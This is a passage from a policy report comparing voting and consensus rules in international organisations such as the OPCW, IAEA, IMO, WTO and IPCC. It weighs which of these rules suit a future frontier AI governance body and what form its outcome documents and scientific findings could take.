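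The majority also began to use elections against Russia. In 2023 Russia lost the ballot for vice-chair and then, in November, its seat on the Executive Council. Its rivals had good reasons to oppose it, since it was at war with Ukraine and many members blamed it for nerve-agent poisonings. But a government that is outvoted and also loses its seats has less reason to help the organisation work. If the same happened to China or the United States in a frontier AI body, the body could lose the cooperation of a state that hosts leading developers.

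### The nuclear agency's votes on Iran

The IAEA is a harder test because an outvoted state did stop cooperating. Under the agency's statute, its 35-member Board of Governors decides most questions by a simple majority of members present and voting, including whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. The budget and a few other matters need a two-thirds majority.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for the first time in nearly 20 years. Iran had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Nineteen members voted in favour, China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. The finding would have failed under the OPCW Council's two-thirds rule, which would have required 24 votes from the Board's 35 members.

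Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next morning, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. On 2 July Iran brought into force a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Some returned in August. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, but by November inspectors had still not visited the bombed enrichment sites.

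The Board voted again on 20 November, 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions. It told Iran to account without delay for its enriched uranium and for the bombed sites. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

It is unclear how much of this the votes caused. Iran's suspension in July followed both the Board's finding and 12 days of bombing, and a state under attack might have shut out inspectors anyway. The effect of the November vote looks clearer, because Iran reacted at once and there had been no new attack, but the vote probably gave Iran an occasion to end an arrangement that was already failing. Iranian officials had called the Cairo agreement obsolete in October, after UN sanctions returned.

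Two earlier cases support the pattern. When the Board voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, Iran stopped allowing the wider inspections it had accepted voluntarily. North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994, days after the Board voted to suspend most technical aid to it. In both cases, the government that cut its ties was the one accused. States that merely voted on the losing side, such as Russia and China, remained members and kept taking part.

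The accused governments also had something to hide, or at least to protect, before anyone voted. Syria had obstructed OPCW staff for years before it lost its voting rights. When a body votes against a state, it loses the access that the state would otherwise have continued to give. That loss was considerable in Iran's case in 2006 but small in Syria's in 2021.

### Did the votes change conduct?

The 2018 vote gave OPCW staff a task they could carry out without Syria's agreement. By May 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team had published three reports on five cases. Arias told the review that in each case the team had found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons. One of the cases was the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people. Governments, courts and historians can use these findings whether or not Russia accepts them.

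The votes had no comparable effect on the Syrian government. In late 2021, months after the suspension, Arias reported that Syria had completed none of the required measures. In 2023 Syria was still refusing a visa to the lead technical expert of the team that checks its declarations. Access improved only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited OPCW staff in. That government had its own reasons to cooperate, including its wish for recognition and sanctions relief.

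Votes might still deter attacks, even if they do not win cooperation. Reports of large chemical attacks in Syria became much rarer after 2018, but the Douma attack came two months before the vote, and other events explain the decline at least as well. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical sites in April 2018, and the government soon recaptured much of the territory where it had been fighting. No one can separate the effect of the OPCW's decision from the effects of these events. To show deterrence, researchers would need evidence from inside the Syrian government, such as orders or minutes in which officials weighed the risk that investigators would name them.

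Iran's conduct does not support the claim that votes bring compliance either. Iran did not give the explanations the Board demanded in June 2025, and it responded to the November demand by ending an inspection agreement. It did remain a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and took part in the May 2026 review, where the Board's finding became part of the dispute over the final document.

A majority in a body for frontier AI could likewise order an investigation, pay for it and publish the result, but it could not get its staff into a laboratory if the government there refused them entry. Founders who want to allow findings by vote therefore have a reason to require members to report regularly and grant access from the start, so that the body already has some of the evidence when a dispute begins.

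## Which rules lie between consensus and majority voting?

Several treaties let most members act over one state's objection while protecting the states that might lose a vote. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on ozone-destroying chemicals by a two-thirds vote, as long as it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed countries. Amendments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, usually take effect unless enough governments object. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, rulings in trade disputes stand unless every member rejects them. The ozone rule has worked for more than 30 years. Problems arose with the shipping rule over a motion to adjourn and with the trade rule over the appointment of judges, steps that the rules did not cover.

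### Separate majorities on ozone

The Montreal Protocol's concurrent majority applies to "adjustments", which change the limit or the phase-out date for a chemical the treaty already covers. A proposal must reach the parties at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, compared with the 24-hour deferral in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The parties must first try to reach consensus and can vote only if that fails. Once adopted, an adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification.

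Under the original 1987 text, the supporters of an adjustment had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. A few large consumers could therefore block a change that nearly every other country wanted. In an amendment published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed in 1990 to replace this test with the two group majorities. China and India, which had stayed outside the treaty, joined within two years. They had also won a fund to help pay for the switch to other chemicals, so the voting rule was at most part of the reason they joined.

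In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out, which developed countries had to finish by 1996. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists further adjustments from 1995 and 1997.

The parties appear to have adopted every adjustment by consensus. Opponents may have given way because they knew they could lose a vote, as at the 1995 conference that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But substitutes also became cheap, and the fund covered much of the developing countries' costs, so governments had less reason to object.

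The procedure does not cover adding new chemicals, which takes an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. Governments first proposed adding hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, in 2009 and did not agree until 2016. A small group can also block an adjustment. The Protocol has roughly 150 developing parties and 50 others, so 25 developed countries could stop a change that all the other parties supported. The habit of seeking consensus can also delay decisions, whatever the voting rule. At their November 2025 meeting, the parties adopted 20 decisions but postponed others, including one on controlled chemicals used as raw materials, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

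### Amendments that take effect unless states object

Under early shipping treaties, an amendment took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two thirds, had formally accepted it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea gained enough acceptances. Governments at the IMO therefore gave later treaties a "tacit acceptance" rule, under which silence counts as consent.

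To amend MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, a committee first approves a draft by simple majority and circulates it. Two thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting must then adopt it. Governments have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months later and, as the IMO explains, binds every party except those that formally objected.

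The tonnage test gives a few states unusual power. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two fifths of the world's tonnage, so they would need little help to block an amendment.

The procedure works well for uncontroversial rules. In spring 2026 the committee adopted stricter limits on sulphur and nitrogen emissions from ships in the North-East Atlantic. They enter into force 16 months later, on 1 September 2027, according to IMO's *MEPC 84th session* (2026).

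### How a motion to adjourn stopped the Net-Zero Framework

The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would set a falling limit on greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed it. In April 2025, 63 states supported the draft (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, 2025). Governments were due to adopt it at a special session in October. Before they met, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the charge (WSOC-TV, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*).

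At the session, the United States proposed returning to explicit acceptance, which would require two thirds of the parties to confirm the framework in writing. It argued that a slower procedure suited such a divisive measure. Most delegations that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, and Brazil warned that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". BIMCO, a shipping industry association, says in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the committee came close to a vote on the question. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn the session for a year.

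That motion needed only a simple majority. It passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Only the 108 parties to MARPOL's air-pollution annex could have voted on the framework itself, so at least 19 of the 127 states that took part in the vote to postpone it had no vote on its adoption. Some or all of those states may have abstained, so they did not necessarily change the result.

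The framework might have failed anyway, since two thirds of 106 votes is 71 and only 49 states voted to continue. Tacit acceptance never applied, because it begins only after adoption.

Letting a simple majority settle procedural questions would have kept Russia from blocking the conventional weapons agenda. But a majority can also use procedure to postpone a decision, as the IMO vote shows. Founders could let a simple majority set the agenda but require two thirds to postpone a scheduled decision beyond the session. At the IMO, that requirement would probably have forced a vote that the framework's supporters would have lost, but each government would have had to take a position on the framework itself.

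The adjournment also delayed work that few governments opposed. Delegates had bundled the North-East Atlantic limits and two other amendments with the framework, and BIMCO called all three "hostage". Once delegates separated the Atlantic limits from the framework, they adopted the limits at the next regular session.

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to end work on the Net-Zero Framework. Several oil producers, including Saudi Arabia and Russia, insisted that any framework rest on consensus (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026). At the spring session, delegates kept negotiating instead of forcing a vote (Schuler, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, 2026).

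In December they approved an outline for a new text instead of reopening the special session. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the new text as weaker. It replaces two tiers of emissions targets with one, at least at first, and lets companies invest in cleaner shipping projects rather than pay into a common fund. The rules could start in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. Talks resume in April 2027, with another key meeting that October, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*.

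The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Governments' cooperation matters because they have to enforce the rules on ships and in ports. But in the 14 months since the adjournment, negotiators have produced a weaker outline, with no assurance that even this will pass. Tonga said it feared that delegates were only delaying the main fights until the next session.

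### Rulings that stand unless everyone rejects them

When the WTO replaced the old trade regime in 1995, its members reversed the consensus rule for disputes. A panel of independent experts hears a complaint, and a body of all members adopts the panel's ruling unless everyone present agrees to reject it. The winning government would have to agree to reject the ruling, so adoption is practically automatic. The same reverse consensus applies to setting up a panel and authorising trade retaliation.

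The dispute over the European Communities' restrictions on banana imports shows the difference. The Communities blocked two rulings against the restrictions in 1993 and 1994. In 1997 they lost again under the new rules and could not block the result. In 1999, WTO members authorised the United States to retaliate against about $191 million of European trade a year.

The weak point was the appeals stage, because members appointed the judges by ordinary consensus and any one member could block an appointment. A losing government could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges and needed three for each case. From 2017 the United States blocked appointments, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers, treated earlier rulings as binding and missed deadlines. In December 2019 the body was left with one judge and could hear no new appeals.

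Members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can block the ruling by filing an appeal that nobody is able to hear. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute appeal process for disputes among themselves in 2020, but the United States has not joined it.

The American complaint has some merit. Reverse consensus leaves governments with almost no way to correct judges who go too far, and blocking appointments was one of the few means of pressure left. A new body could avoid both problems by letting, say, three quarters of its members overturn a ruling and by keeping judges in office until members appoint their successors.

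### Acting without the accused state

In January 1992 the members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted a narrower exception to consensus, known as consensus minus one. If a state is responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the other members can act without its consent. They may make declarations or take other political steps, but only outside that state's territory.

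Within months they used the rule against Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia, and in July they suspended the country from their meetings. In 1993 Yugoslavia refused to let the organisation's monitoring missions in Kosovo and two other regions continue. As in Iran's disputes with the nuclear agency, the accused state responded to a decision against it by withdrawing access.

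The members have not suspended another state since. The main obstacle is that a single ally of the accused state can block the decision. Russia went along with Yugoslavia's suspension in 1992, but after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Belarus could have blocked a similar move against Russia. Some governments also wanted to keep Russia in one of the few security forums it still shared with the West.

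OSCE members have got more use from a rule that lets a minority start an inquiry. Under the Moscow Mechanism, agreed in 1991, ten states can have experts examine a serious threat to human rights in another member state without that state's consent. In March 2022, 45 states used it to investigate the war in Ukraine, and the experts reported the next month. The experts could not enter a state that refused them, but Russia had no veto over the inquiry or the publication of its findings.

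### Opt-outs and weighted votes

An opt-out lets a state reject a decision for itself without blocking it for others. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, bind every member that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, and they took effect for most other members that September. But the state that opts out may be the one whose participation matters most.

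Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually in line with their money or economic size. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), amendments and changes to members' quotas need 85% of the votes, and Forethought notes that the United States is the only member that can block them alone. Weights can become outdated. At the World Bank, votes follow ownership shares, and Forethought cites the criticism that American influence there now exceeds what the United States pays.

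At Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that the United States helped to found in 1964, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which required some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could find without Europe. The Europeans could use the delay to bargain but could not block a decision indefinitely.

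### Which rule suits which decision on AI?

| Rule | Who can block | Who must comply | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent majority (ozone adjustments) | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group | All parties | The existing limits stay |
| Tacit acceptance (MARPOL) | More than a third of those voting on adoption; later, a third of the parties or the owners of half the tonnage | All parties except formal objectors | An adopted amendment takes effect |
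| Reverse consensus (WTO disputes) | Only all members together, though one member can block the appointment of appeal judges | The governments in the dispute | The ruling stands, unless the loser appeals |
| Consensus minus one (OSCE) | Any member except the accused | No state by law, since the steps are political | The accused faces no collective action |
| Opt-out (health regulations) | No single state, once the members have adopted the change | All members except those that reject it in time | The change takes effect |
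| Weighted vote (IMF amendments) | Members with more than 15% of the votes | All members | The existing rules stay |

A training-compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a model falls under extra rules. It needs frequent revision because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Tacit acceptance suits these revisions because a proposed update takes effect unless enough governments object. MARPOL's 16 months would be too slow, but the objection period can be shorter. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. Some draft AI agreements would also allow temporary emergency changes.

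However, a threshold also determines which companies bear the costs, so it is not purely technical. In the shipping talks, several governments objected that negotiators were using a treaty on pollution standards to create a new charge. To avoid a similar dispute, the founders of an AI body could let the threshold change by tacit acceptance within an agreed range and require a concurrent majority for any change beyond it.

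They would also have to decide who can object. If states with half of the world's AI computing power could block an update, as states with half the shipping tonnage can, the United States could probably do so alone. Without such a threshold, it could still exempt itself if the body copied MARPOL's individual opt-out. The ozone rule gives more complete coverage because it allows no opt-out, but a leading AI power might refuse to join on those terms.

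A body should ask for governments' express support, rather than rely on their silence, when it makes political judgements such as whether to halt a type of training or suspend a member, because governments have to defend these decisions at home and carry them out. A concurrent majority can provide that support while protecting the states with leading developers, but the strength of the protection depends on which states belong to that group. If the group contains only the United States and China, each has a veto, but in a group of five the other three states can outvote them both.

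A body that judges whether a state has broken its promises needs a decision rule that doesn't let that state block the finding. Reverse consensus would work if independent experts made the finding and no single government could block their appointment. Consensus minus one would be of little use against the United States or China, because either could block a finding with the support of just one other state.

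## What form should the outcome document take?

No single document can describe a dispute frankly and also commit every government to a response. A chair who writes alone can be frank because no delegation has to approve the text, but that text commits nobody. Governments that negotiate a text commit themselves to it politically, but they usually have to drop whatever an important participant dislikes. AI meetings since 2023 have used both forms, though governments have not yet used either to check whether anyone kept the promises made at the previous meeting.

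### Six forms of outcome

The forms differ mainly in who authorises them, which determines how much power a single objecting government has. In the table below, a "political commitment" is a public promise that no court can enforce.

| Form | Who authorises it | Status | What a single objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated declaration | All participating governments, usually by consensus | Political commitment by all of them | Block the whole text |
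| Separate decisions | The members, one decision at a time | Binding or political, depending on the body's powers | Under consensus, block the decision it dislikes |
| Chair's summary | The chair | The chair's own account, with no commitment | Dispute it in public, or try to keep it out of the official record |
| Procedural report | All participating governments, usually by consensus | Official record of the meeting | Delay or block it |
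| Joint statement open to signature | The governments that sign | Political commitment by the signatories | Decline to sign |
| National reports | Each government for itself | That government's own account | Send in an empty report, or none |

Objectors can sometimes block even a chair's summary. In August 2023, the chair of a Non-Proliferation Treaty preparatory meeting in Vienna withdrew his factual summary after Iran objected to listing it among the official papers. Founders can prevent this by giving the chair a right to publish. Even a summary that delegates accept into the record gains little authority. When UN delegates "take note" of a document, they express neither approval nor disapproval.

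Chairs can also claim too much. *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summed up an earlier meeting held by the UN's telecommunications agency, with participants from about 170 countries. The co-chairs wrote that their ten points reflected "the co-chairs' vision" and, in the next sentence, that these represented "the commitment of diverse stakeholders". But the co-chairs could not commit thousands of other people by summarising what they heard.

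A procedural report has no agreed substance, but it settles basic facts such as who attended. Accounts of the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva differ on attendance. At the closing ceremony, transcribed in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a co-chair cited more than 4,200 registered participants and nearly 170 states. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives 163 delegations. At a side meeting, the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Part of the gap may be due to people who registered but did not attend.

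A joint statement shows exactly who supports a position, as the one by 71 states did after the 2023 chemical weapons review failed. More governments can also sign later. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, gained ten partners in June 2026 and now has 24 signatories. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Tanner and colleagues also summarise an expert meeting where several participants feared that the two initiatives would deepen the division of AI governance into two camps.

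National reports avoid the need for agreement, but governments often fail to submit them. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information on their laboratories and disease outbreaks every year, and in most years since, fewer than half have done so.

Deciding each part of the document separately limits how much any one objection can block. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a similar approach for the UN, with a single framework and annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out. One pillar would include a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Governments could agree on the overall framework and postpone a disputed annex, as long as no one made the whole package depend on that annex.

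### The summary of the first UN Dialogue

The Global Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their summary on 8 September 2026, two months after the meeting. It is 18 pages long, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). In Geneva, Tammsaar had promised the summary would reflect "both the convergence and the diversity of views expressed".

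The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development and people's lives, provided that governments weigh its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gain access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
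- Governments and others must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children from harm in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place for cooperation.

None of the four mentions frontier AI, loss of control or the use of AI to build weapons. The subject did come up in Geneva, where, according to a United Nations transcript, one session co-chair recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* recounts that civil-society coalitions wanted the summary to include red lines, among them a ban on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

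No government could have vetoed a fifth area on frontier risks, so it was probably left out because too few governments asked for it. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found very little in participants' statements about a forum to keep AI from threatening peace or security. Co-chairs who write the document alone don't have to resolve objections, but they cannot honestly report a convergence that governments did not express.

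The third area, human rights, shows a different weakness. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. It concluded that a rights-based approach divides governments, yet the co-chairs listed human rights as an area of emerging convergence. Silence in a short speech is not opposition, and all these states had accepted human rights as one of the Dialogue's subjects when they created it. But only a negotiation would have shown whether they agreed on more than the words. The UN published the national statements, which allowed readers to check the co-chairs' reading, and a review body should do the same.

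The co-chairs acknowledged some disagreements. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes them as noting that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". This is useful to the next co-chairs, but outsiders cannot learn from it which governments disagree or why.

Most published assessments of the Dialogue came before the summary. At the July expert meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, several participants were optimistic, and more than one thought the Dialogue was the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. Aneja and Gupta (2026) object in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN lacks the authority to turn such talks into enforceable commitments, and that researchers and campaigners had already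 documented many of the harms. They also criticise the absence of the United States, but Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke there.

In Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Had a North Star*, the human rights group WITNESS complained that some major frontier developers were missing and that rights and guardrails received too little discussion. Participants at the Global Network Initiative's side meeting wanted more openness about how organisers set the agenda, and concrete commitments such as red lines and a principle that AI systems must remain controllable. Many of these critics belong to organisations that campaign for stronger rules. They were partly criticising the Dialogue for not making commitments that its mandate did not allow.

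The form will change at the second session on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek "common understandings" among governments as well as write a summary. If they work by consensus, a single government could block an understanding, though none could block the first summary. The co-chairs could reduce this risk by proposing a separate understanding on each priority, so that an objection to a passage on frontier models would not also remove one on protecting children.

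### Four summit declarations

The AI summit declarations combine two of the six forms. The host negotiates the wording with its guests, and each government then decides whether to sign. No single government can block publication of the text, but the host has a reason to weaken it to gain an important signature.

| Summit | Signatories | Did the US, China and the UK sign? | Wording on severe risks |
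|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | The US and the UK | Severe risks from AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, or that evades human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | China | No mention of catastrophic harm; safety is one aim among several |
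| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | All three | No mention of catastrophic harm; a call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI |

The governments that declined did so for different reasons. China gave no public explanation in Seoul. The United Kingdom said that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The United States did not explain in detail why it refused to sign in Paris, but it probably thought the text leaned too far towards regulation, since Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A stronger passage on severe risks might therefore have won over the British, but would have been unlikely to attract the Americans.

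The number of signatories roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, while the wording on severe risks became weaker, as we would expect from the earlier example of five states. The Seoul ministers' statement also fits this pattern, since it was more specific than the Bletchley text and China did not sign it. But the hosts also changed the theme, from safety in Britain to "action" in France and "impact" in India, and the US government changed less than a month before the Paris summit. Four texts are too few to tell how much of the weakening came from adding signatories.

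*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a more targeted approach focused on security risks may be more practical than the broad summit series. Under this approach, fewer governments would sign a joint statement with more precise wording. The statement would be worth more than the New Delhi text if both the United States and China signed it, and perhaps less if either did not.

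Signing also did not ensure that governments followed up. In Seoul, ministers said they would work on thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds, and governments did not explain the omission. A political commitment puts little pressure on governments if nobody is assigned to ask about it at the next meeting.

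At Bletchley, the UK Government issued a chair's statement alongside the declaration. In it, the chair recorded that participants considered misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability particularly pressing. The UK could report this view without asking 28 governments to sign it. Hosts of later summits, or of a review body, could use a chair's statement to record any severe risks that the declaration leaves out.

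### Separating the review from the plan

Governments at a review usually put their assessment of the past and their plans for the future in one text. The assessment tends to divide them more, because a government that broke a promise has to accept a finding against itself. It can accept a future duty more easily, hoping to meet it or to interpret it loosely.

The case for issuing the assessment of the past and the plan for the future separately rests on a few reviews in which governments agreed only on the plan. These include the 2010 nuclear review, the November 2026 conference on conventional weapons, and the biological weapons review of December 2022. In 2022, the parties could not agree on their usual article-by-article review amid a dispute over Russia's accusations about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine, so they left it out but still set up their working group.

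These cases show that governments can adopt a plan without agreeing on an assessment, but not that separating the two would have saved the failed reviews. The governments in all three cases wanted some agreement on future action, while in 2026 the United States and Iran may not have wanted one enough to set their quarrel aside.

One objection is that states trade concessions in one part for concessions in the other. This objection also applied to the attempt to rescue part of the 2026 nuclear package. If founders take the assessment out of the bargain, a government can no longer admit a failing in return for technical help or a softer duty, and its critics can no longer offer to drop a criticism. The objection matters most where a state's own admission is valuable, for example because it could lead to inspections. It matters less if the body mainly needs an accurate public account, which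 a chair or a group of experts can provide without the state's agreement.

Critics can also argue that governments need to agree on the problem before they can agree on a plan. If governments never accept that developers fail to report incidents, opponents of a stricter rule can deny that there is a problem to solve. An independent account cannot end that argument, but opponents would then have to dispute specific figures.

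Separating the assessment from the plan can also fail, because a government may threaten to block the plan unless the chair softens the assessment. Requiring the chair to publish the assessment a month before negotiations open can prevent this, since a threat made during the talks would come too late to change it. But a government criticized in the assessment might then arrive angry and refuse everything, so founders would be accepting some risk to the plan in return for a franker assessment.

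Parties to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, kept both parts in one text. Every five years they assess their collective progress instead of judging individual states. In December 2023 nearly 200 parties agreed by consensus that they were not on track to meet the treaty's goals, and called for a transition away from fossil fuels. This approach is easier when many countries share the blame. Most readers would take a finding about frontier AI "developers collectively" to be about a handful of companies in the United States and China. Those two governments would probably resist it almost as firmly as a finding that named them.

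Separate texts look like the better choice for a new AI body, because governments without a treaty to fall back on would lose more if a combined text failed.

### One finding in three documents

In a hypothetical case, independent investigators identify 40 serious incidents at frontier developers in one year. The developers had reported 26 of them. Country A accounts for 20 of the 40 incidents, and its developers had reported 11 of those. The finding that reporting was incomplete might read as follows.

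| Document | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Chair's summary | "Investigators identified 40 serious incidents, of which developers had reported 26. Many delegations considered reporting incomplete. One questioned how the investigators had defined an incident." |
| Negotiated declaration | "We recognise the importance of timely incident reporting and encourage developers, as appropriate and consistent with national law, to strengthen their practices." |
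| Country A's national report | "Developers reported 11 serious incidents under national law. The responsible authority found no breaches." |

The chair can print the figures and record Country A's objection, but no government has promised to do anything about the 14 missing reports. In the declaration, every government, including Country A, supports better reporting, but the figures are gone, and the phrases "as appropriate" and "national law" let each government decide whether its developers need to change. If the other governments issued a joint statement instead, they could keep the figures and promise to make reporting compulsory, but Country A, where half the incidents happened, would not sign.

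Country A's own report may be accurate and still mislead, because it leaves out the nine incidents its developers did not report. Its law may also define an incident more narrowly than the investigators did. Participants at the meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues warned that different reporting methods could make comparison between jurisdictions meaningless, and noted that California and New York had coordinated their definitions for this reason. They also pointed out that outsiders can see little of developers' internal safety work, so the investigators' total of 40 might also be too low.

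A common reporting form would help with some of this. It could define "serious incident" and require each government to list any it learned about from anyone other than the developer. Country A would then have to disclose the nine incidents, explain why they did not count, or say that it had not known about them.

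## Who should approve the scientific findings?

For frontier AI, the experts who write the findings should approve them, and governments should respond in a separate document. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, which makes it harder for them to dispute the science later. But they can also delete passages that embarrass them, and approving the summaries has not reliably made them act. The two international reports on AI avoid these deletions and the delay of line-by-line approval, but no government has accepted their contents.

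| Body | What governments do | Who approves the text | How disagreement appears | Time per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Agree the outline, nominate authors, comment on drafts | Governments, line by line for the summary | Fixed terms for confidence and likelihood | Six to seven years per cycle |
| International AI Safety Report | Nominate advisers to the chair | The experts, led by the chair | The text can note dissenting views | About a year |
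| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Appoint the members | The Panel | A general statement of "broad consensus" | Yearly; about three months for the first |

### How governments approve an IPCC summary

For their reports, IPCC authors assess published research and do no new research. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how they work. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau picks the authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. The authors settle differences by discussion rather than by vote. They express any remaining uncertainty in terms with fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%.

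Governments agree on the outline, comment on drafts alongside outside experts, and approve the summary for policymakers. For the approval, delegates and authors usually meet for about a week and go through the summary sentence by sentence. The authors can refuse wording that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments then accept the full report, which often runs to more than a thousand pages, without negotiating its text.

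If governments cannot reach consensus on a report, the IPCC's procedures allow them to explain their differing views and have those views recorded. One objection therefore need not stop a summary. In practice, delegates usually rewrite or drop the disputed sentence rather than record the disagreement.

### What governments change

In a 2016 study in *Science Advances*, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of IPCC summaries with the approved versions. The summaries grew by 17% to 53% during government review and approval. The researchers followed only one summary through every stage. Its authors made most of the changes before the final session, in response to written comments, and those changes mainly improved clarity and rigour. Changes made in the session did more to add examples and make the text relevant to policy.

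Unlike other passages, politically sensitive ones got shorter during approval. In Berlin in April 2014, governments approving a summary on how to cut emissions removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that delegates also cut almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

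An approval session on AI would put similar passages at risk. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. Either government could accept those numbers and still want them out of a summary, because they identify the states that any limits would affect most.

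The IPCC's governments have also used consensus to delay its scientific assessments. At meetings in Sofia in 2024, and in Hangzhou and Lima in 2025, they failed to agree on a timetable for the seventh assessment. Many wanted the main reports ready for the review of the Paris Agreement due in 2028. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, objected that a faster schedule would leave too little time, especially for authors and reviewers in developing countries. That concern is reasonable, but the lack of a timetable also benefits any government that wants to delay findings it expects to dislike.

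### Experts who write under a chair

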